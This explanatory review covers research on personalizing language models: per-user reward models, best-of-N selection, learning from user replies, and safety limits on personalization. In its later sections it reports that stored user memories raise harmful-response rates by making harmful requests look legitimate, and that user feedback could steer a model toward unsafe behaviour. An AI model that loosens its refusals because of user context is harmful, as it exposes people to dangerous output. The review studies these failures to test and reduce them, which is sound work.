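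The Pref-LaMP results compare the actual output. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap between the words of a generated title and those of the author's own.

| Method | Reward model accuracy (%) | ROUGE-1, 0.5B model | ROUGE-1, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | – | 40.3 | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0 | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5 | 40.9 | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6 | 31.0 | 37.6 |
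| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 40.0 | 48.9 |

LoRe and the pooled model produced equally good titles, even though their accuracy differed by 19 points. In-context learning, which here means putting some of the user's earlier comparisons in the prompt, beat every reward-guided method by about 3 points with the 7-billion-parameter model. It also led at 3 billion parameters, but not at 0.5 or 1.5 billion.

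Pref-LaMP is an imperfect test of personal taste. The rejected title in each pair comes from a similar paper, so a reward model can often pick the right title by checking which one fits the abstract, without using any information about the author. This may help explain why the pooled model scored 85%. The reward models were also small, with at most 0.5 billion parameters, and Rezk and colleagues did not use them to train a policy for each user. Their results are evidence against using small learned reward models to guide decoding, but they do not show how well larger reward models or per-user training would work.

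The results also show that a common evaluation, scoring guided output with the same reward model that guided it, can mislead. The pooled reward model scored titles generated with its guidance above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, but ROUGE-1 rose by only about half a point with a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Choosing among finished responses

A system can avoid scoring unfinished text by generating *N* complete responses and picking the one with the highest reward. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, estimate the expected quality of the chosen response as

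$$U_u(N) \approx \mu_u + \rho_u\,\sigma_u\,c\sqrt{\ln N}$$

Here μ_u is the average quality of the responses for that user, σ_u is the spread of that quality, *c* is a constant, and ρ_u is the correlation between the learned reward and true quality. More candidates help only if ρ_u is positive, and they make the output worse if it is negative.

Zhang and He measured quality by overlap with the user's own writing. In their experiments, a pooled reward model ranked candidates backwards for 46% of queries about paper titles. Separate models for each user correlated better with measured quality on average, but gave almost no useful signal for 25% of users on product reviews. They then trained the per-user models to predict a variance along with each score, so that unpredictable examples had less influence on training. With 30 candidates, this closed 51% to 84% of the gap between random and perfect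 selection across five tasks.

Large general-purpose reward models do little better than the pooled one. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, giving each the user's profile and 64 candidate outputs per prompt. The best captured at most 23% of the possible gain, and under 12% on eight of nine datasets. A ranker with about 3 million parameters did better on all nine. It uses the language model's internal representations and is trained on text the users wrote. Guiding decoding with the same ranker typically worked only as well as picking the best of two to four candidates.

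Perfect selection is an unrealistic standard, however, because it requires comparing each candidate with what the user actually wrote. ROUGE-L and BLEU, two measures of word overlap, gave the same candidate the top score in only 12% to 37% of cases, so some of the possible gain comes from chance matches in wording that no knowledge of the user could predict.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested reward models on 2,830 pairs of responses, one written to meet a particular user's requirements and the other to miss them. The highest accuracy was Gemini-3-Flash's 75.94% on lifestyle questions. The models did not see the user's profile, so this figure reflects how far general judgments of quality overlap with personal ones. Human raters also scored the preferred responses higher on general helpfulness, at about 4.9 out of 5 against 4.4 for the others. Giving the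 models the raw profile lowered their accuracy, but first turning it into a list of likely requirements restored accuracy and often improved it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also found that a selection from a user's value profile worked better than the full profile.

Fine-tuned versions of VPL scored 58% to 67% and PAL about 50%, but these methods rely on repeated comparisons, and the benchmark has only one question per user. Benchmark scores predicted the quality of the resulting responses better than two older benchmarks did, but still weakly, with rank correlations across six reward models of 0.26 for choosing among candidates and 0.37 for training a policy.

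### Learning from the user's replies

A system can also learn from conversation without a reward model. In SDPO, the method of Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, the model writes a response *y* to a conversation *x*, and the user replies with a message *o*. The system then adds the reply to the prompt and recomputes how likely the model would have been to write each word of its earlier response:

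$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i\,|\,x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\,|\,x, y_{<i})}$$

Training makes words with a positive value more likely and words with a negative value less likely. If the user asks for a more formal version of an email, "Hey" gets a negative value. If the user changes the subject, the values stay close to zero, so the model hardly changes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who liked concise, casual summaries for beginners. The trained model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. This matched or exceeded the performance of a model with the full description of the user in its prompt. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model adapted quickly. Another language model both played the user and judged the results, so these figures do not measure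 how fast SDPO would learn from real people, who may complain less consistently or leave. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that SDPO cannot by itself distinguish helpful feedback from attempts to steer the model toward unsafe behavior.

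## Shared safety limits and what personalization costs

A system that learns to please one user may become less honest or less safe. Guan and colleagues address this by giving universal values priority, so the system optimizes for personal preferences only within the limits those values set.

### Why the form of the rule matters

The survey states this rule only in words. One can write it mathematically in two ways, which behave differently when a preference is strong. The formulas below are an explanation and do not come from the survey. Let *s(y)* be a safety score from 0 to 1 that is the same for every user, and let *R^u(y)* be the user's own score for the response. A weighted sum adds the two and picks the response with the highest total:

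$$\max_y\; R^u(y) + w\,s(y)$$

A constraint removes every response whose safety score is below a threshold τ, then picks the user's favorite from the rest:

$$\max_y\; R^u(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(y) \ge \tau$$

Suppose a harmless answer has a safety score of 0.9 and a harmful one 0.1, while the user scores them 0.2 and 1. With a safety weight of *w* = 2, the harmless answer wins the weighted sum by 2.0 to 1.2. If the user's scores were three times as large, the harmful answer would win by 3.2 to 2.4. A constraint that sets a minimum safety score of τ = 0.5 would exclude the harmful answer however highly the user scored it.

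A very large weight could also work, because the survey limits each stance to between -1 and 1. But with 90 dimensions, as in AlignX, and ratings from 0 to 1, the personal scores of two responses can differ by up to 90 points. In the example, *w* would have to be above 112 to outweigh that. A trivial safety difference between two harmless answers, such as 0.90 against 0.92, would then outweigh the user's strongest feelings about two qualities. A constraint lets the user's taste alone decide among safe answers, although it needs a safety score that is accurate near the threshold.

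Guan and colleagues write of boundaries, which suggests a constraint, but also of "universal value weights" that follow from ethical principles, which suggests a weighted sum. They do not name the principles or give a procedure for enforcing the rule. The multi-objective methods they review are designed to find good compromises between goals, which is a different task from putting one goal above the others. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a paper on personalized reward models, suggests either adding penalty terms during training, which works like a weighted sum, or combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters the output, which works like a constraint.

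Helpfulness is harder to fit into the rule because it is a shared limit that users also define differently. The survey's opening examples list individual wishes under all three universal values. On gene editing, helpfulness means more technical detail for one user and more practical implications for another. On what happens after death, the honesty entry is "more empirical evidence" for one user and "more biblical teachings" for the other. If honesty is a shared limit, it must allow both answers, and the survey does not explain what it would then exclude. The limits can also conflict. A refusal is harmless but unhelpful, so a dangerous request may have no response that meets a threshold for both.

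A shared limit can also be too loose for a particular person. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on chatbots that make recommendations, gives horror movies and non-halal food as examples, since their suitability depends on a user's age, culture or history of trauma. Constraints can handle this because the system can add limits for one user without relaxing those that apply to everyone.

### The personalization tax

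Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured what reward models gain and lose when they adapt to individuals. They compared eight methods. Two ignore the user; one uses an existing reward model with no further training, and the other trains a reward model on pooled comparisons. A third method trains a separate model for each user. The rest include VPL and PRM, the latter of which trains one model on everyone's data along with a learned vector for each user.

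The three datasets differ in how much their users disagree. P-Soups gives simulated users opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models as its users. For TL;DR, the researchers used the judgments of its five most active human annotators.

| | P-Soups | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which any users disagree | 100% | 87% | 49% |
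| Each user's agreement with the majority vote | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Accuracy of the pooled model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Accuracy of separate models | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Accuracy of PRM | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The choice of method mattered most where users disagreed most. Dong and colleagues report differences of up to 36%. This matches the percentage-point gap on P-Soups between PRM and a model given only a user ID in its prompt, which scored 50%. But PRM needs plenty of data. With 1,000 training samples from P-Soups, it reached only 55%, while separate models reached 74%.

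Personalization helped the minority user in PersonalLLM, whose choices matched the majority vote only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted 35% of this user's choices, PRM 57% and the user's own model 71%. None of the other seven users lost more than 5 points when a separate model replaced the pooled one. VPL matched the pooled model's accuracy exactly for all eight users, which would be expected if it had learned to ignore its user variable, the failure that Kim and Kim describe.

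To look for side effects, Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on each dataset. They then tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. They report that scores on the safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%, and they call this drop the personalization tax.

| Model | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) |
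|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92 | 84 |
| P-Soups, pooled | 70 | 58 |
| P-Soups, separate | 82 | 77 |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 83 | 75 |
| PersonalLLM, separate | 88 | 83 |
| TL;DR, pooled | 87 | 83 |
| TL;DR, separate | 93 | 84 |

The 20% figure is hard to reconcile with these detailed results. The separate models lost at most 10 points on either test, while the pooled models lost up to 26. Pooling did more damage on all three datasets, so personalization cannot be the whole cause. A likelier cause is fine-tuning on comparisons unrelated to safety, which can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Contradictory labels from users who disagree may make this worse. Dong and colleagues did not test whether adding safety comparisons to each user's data would prevent the loss.

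The separate models lost nothing on TL;DR, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the dataset's limited room for personalization. Its annotators mostly agreed, so the models had little to learn about any one of them. The models predicted 65% of choices correctly, the same as before fine-tuning, which suggests that training changed them little.

These experiments provide little evidence about the size of the tax in current products. Two of the three datasets have simulated users who never contradict themselves, and the base model was Llama-2-7B, from 2023. The experiments also measure the accuracy of reward models, which Rezk and colleagues found to be a poor predictor of the responses those models help produce.

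Personalizing through the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, but it can still cause errors. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) evaluates 14 models. The strongest, GPT-4.1 and Llama3-70B, failed with personalization on 5% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. Models with around 7 billion parameters could fail on more than 20%. Pref-Aligner, a two-stage method, improved robustness by an average of 25%.

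### Memory and harmful requests

Stored memories of a user can weaken a model's refusals even when the memories are true and harmless. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced PS-Bench, which gives a model the same harmful requests with and without memories of the user. The memories come from simulated conversations about everyday topics such as work and hobbies. An automatic judge, which the researchers checked against human ratings, decides whether each response is harmful.

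They tested five models, each with five different memory systems:

| Model | Harmful responses without memory (%) | With memory, lowest to highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5–29.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8–29.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9–24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0–22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4–30.9 |

The rate rose by between 15.8% and 243.7% relative to the same model without memory. In absolute terms, the increases ranged from 3.7 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 21.9 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. The 243.7% increase is partly due to DeepSeek's low starting rate.

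Guo and colleagues call the cause "intent legitimation," meaning that harmless facts about a user lead the model to treat a harmful request as if it had a harmless purpose. They found some support for this in Qwen3-8B, where adding memories moved the model's internal representations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones.

The increase also depended on the memory's design. In four of the five models, it was smallest with Mem0, which stores relatively abstract memories. Guo and colleagues conclude that detailed records of past events carry more risk. But in GPT-4o the increase was smallest with Amem, which keeps such records, so abstraction is not a reliable safeguard.

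Their remedy keeps the memories but, before the model uses them, identifies any that might make the request look justified and instructs the model not to use personal information to excuse something unsafe. They report results for GPT-4o-mini with three memory systems. The harmful response rate fell from 28.7% to 19.6% with MemOS, 28.5% to 19.4% with MemU, and 29.7% to 24.1% with Amem. On a separate test of how well the system uses its memories, MemOS's score rose slightly, MemU's fell slightly, and Amem's fell by 18.6%.

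With MemOS and MemU, the reminder brought the rate below the 23.1% for GPT-4o-mini without any memory. The reminder may therefore make the model more cautious in general. If so, its success is weaker evidence that intent legitimation explains the original increase. The study also tested only single requests, with three memories retrieved each time and no outside tools.

PS-Bench also exposes a weakness in the constraint. If the model itself judges whether a response is safe, and the user's memories are in its prompt, then *s(y)* is no longer the same for every user. A separate safety check that never receives the memories would avoid this, but it would also miss facts that call for more caution, such as the trauma history in the *SafeCRS* example. Designers could let personal information tighten the limits but never loosen them, but the model would then refuse some people with a good reason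 to ask, such as a doctor with a question about overdoses.

### Privacy, bias and polarization

Guan and colleagues list several other risks. Criminals could use a person's profile to write convincing phishing messages, and attackers could extract preferences or past conversations from a trained model. Personalized responses could reinforce a user's biases, and the user's reactions could then strengthen the effect. People with less money or technical skill may benefit less. If everyone mostly sees views they already hold, society could become more polarized.

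Much of the support for these warnings comes from research on other technologies. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) draw on studies of social media, recommendation services and search engines in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, a *Nature Machine Intelligence* article that the survey cites. They do not rank the risks by likelihood or severity. They also note that inferring preferences from behavior makes profiling and invasions of privacy more likely, while asking users for explicit ratings does more to reinforce their existing selections.

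*Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized LLMs*, by Chaturvedi, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Vijjini, offers some direct evidence of unequal quality. GPT-3.5's accuracy on general knowledge and math questions varied when the researchers personalized it. That model is old, and the result does not demonstrate the feedback loop that the survey warns about. On privacy, Guo and colleagues found that the effect of memory depended partly on whether it contained identifying details, which supports storing fewer such details.

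The evidence on polarization is less clear, because unpersonalized models may narrow opinion in another way. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

The survey's technical remedies are federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's raw data in one place; differential privacy, which adds noise so that the result reveals little about any one person; and methods for reducing bias. It also recommends regular audits, clear policies and ways for users to understand and control their profiles. Guan and colleagues present no results for any of these measures and say that combining them with effective personalization remains difficult. One difficulty is that differential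 privacy can protect the parts of a reward model that all users share, but a user's own weights have to depend on that user's data.

### Whether bounds make the risks manageable

The survey doesn't say who decides what the universal values require. Kirk and colleagues had treated this as the main question a year earlier, and they proposed three tiers of limits. The law comes first and rules out material such as incitement to genocide, whatever a user wants. Within the law, each developer sets its own policy, so one might allow a model to adopt far-left or far-right values while another permits only centrist positions. Users control what is left, such as style and reading level. Each tier constrains the ones below it. Unlike the survey's universal values, these limits openly differ between countries and companies. Because they are prohibitions, they also avoid the problem of making helpfulness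 a limit.

Gârbacea defends personalization against the objection that it is inherently too dangerous. The argument is a position paper with no experiments of its own. Gârbacea accepts that personalized models could manipulate users, trap them in filter bubbles, invade their privacy or keep their values from developing, but considers these risks "real but manageable" under bounded personalization. The boundary depends on who bears the consequences:

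- Style, tone and level of detail mostly affect the user, so a system may adapt them freely.
- Value-laden topics and vulnerable users require safeguards such as transparency and user control.
- Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and anything that could harm other people must stay the same for everyone.

The two experiments suggest that choosing the right behaviors to personalize is not enough to keep a model safe. The P-Soups users differed only in expertise, informativeness and style, which Gârbacea would let a system adapt freely, yet their separate models lost 10 points on the safety test. In PS-Bench, nobody asked for a different safety standard and the memories were harmless, but harmful responses increased with every model and every memory system. Adapting one behavior can change another, so developers need to test safety after personalization as well as before.

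The results are weaker evidence against the claim that the risks are manageable. Pooled training reduced safety more than training separate models did, and with two of the three memory systems, the reminder more than reversed the increase in harmful responses. Gârbacea also calls for adversarial testing of the personalization mechanism, which could reveal both problems before release. But even with the reminder, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful responses to between 19% and 24% of the requests. Neither experiment included an independent filter on the output, so neither tested the strictest version of bounded personalization.
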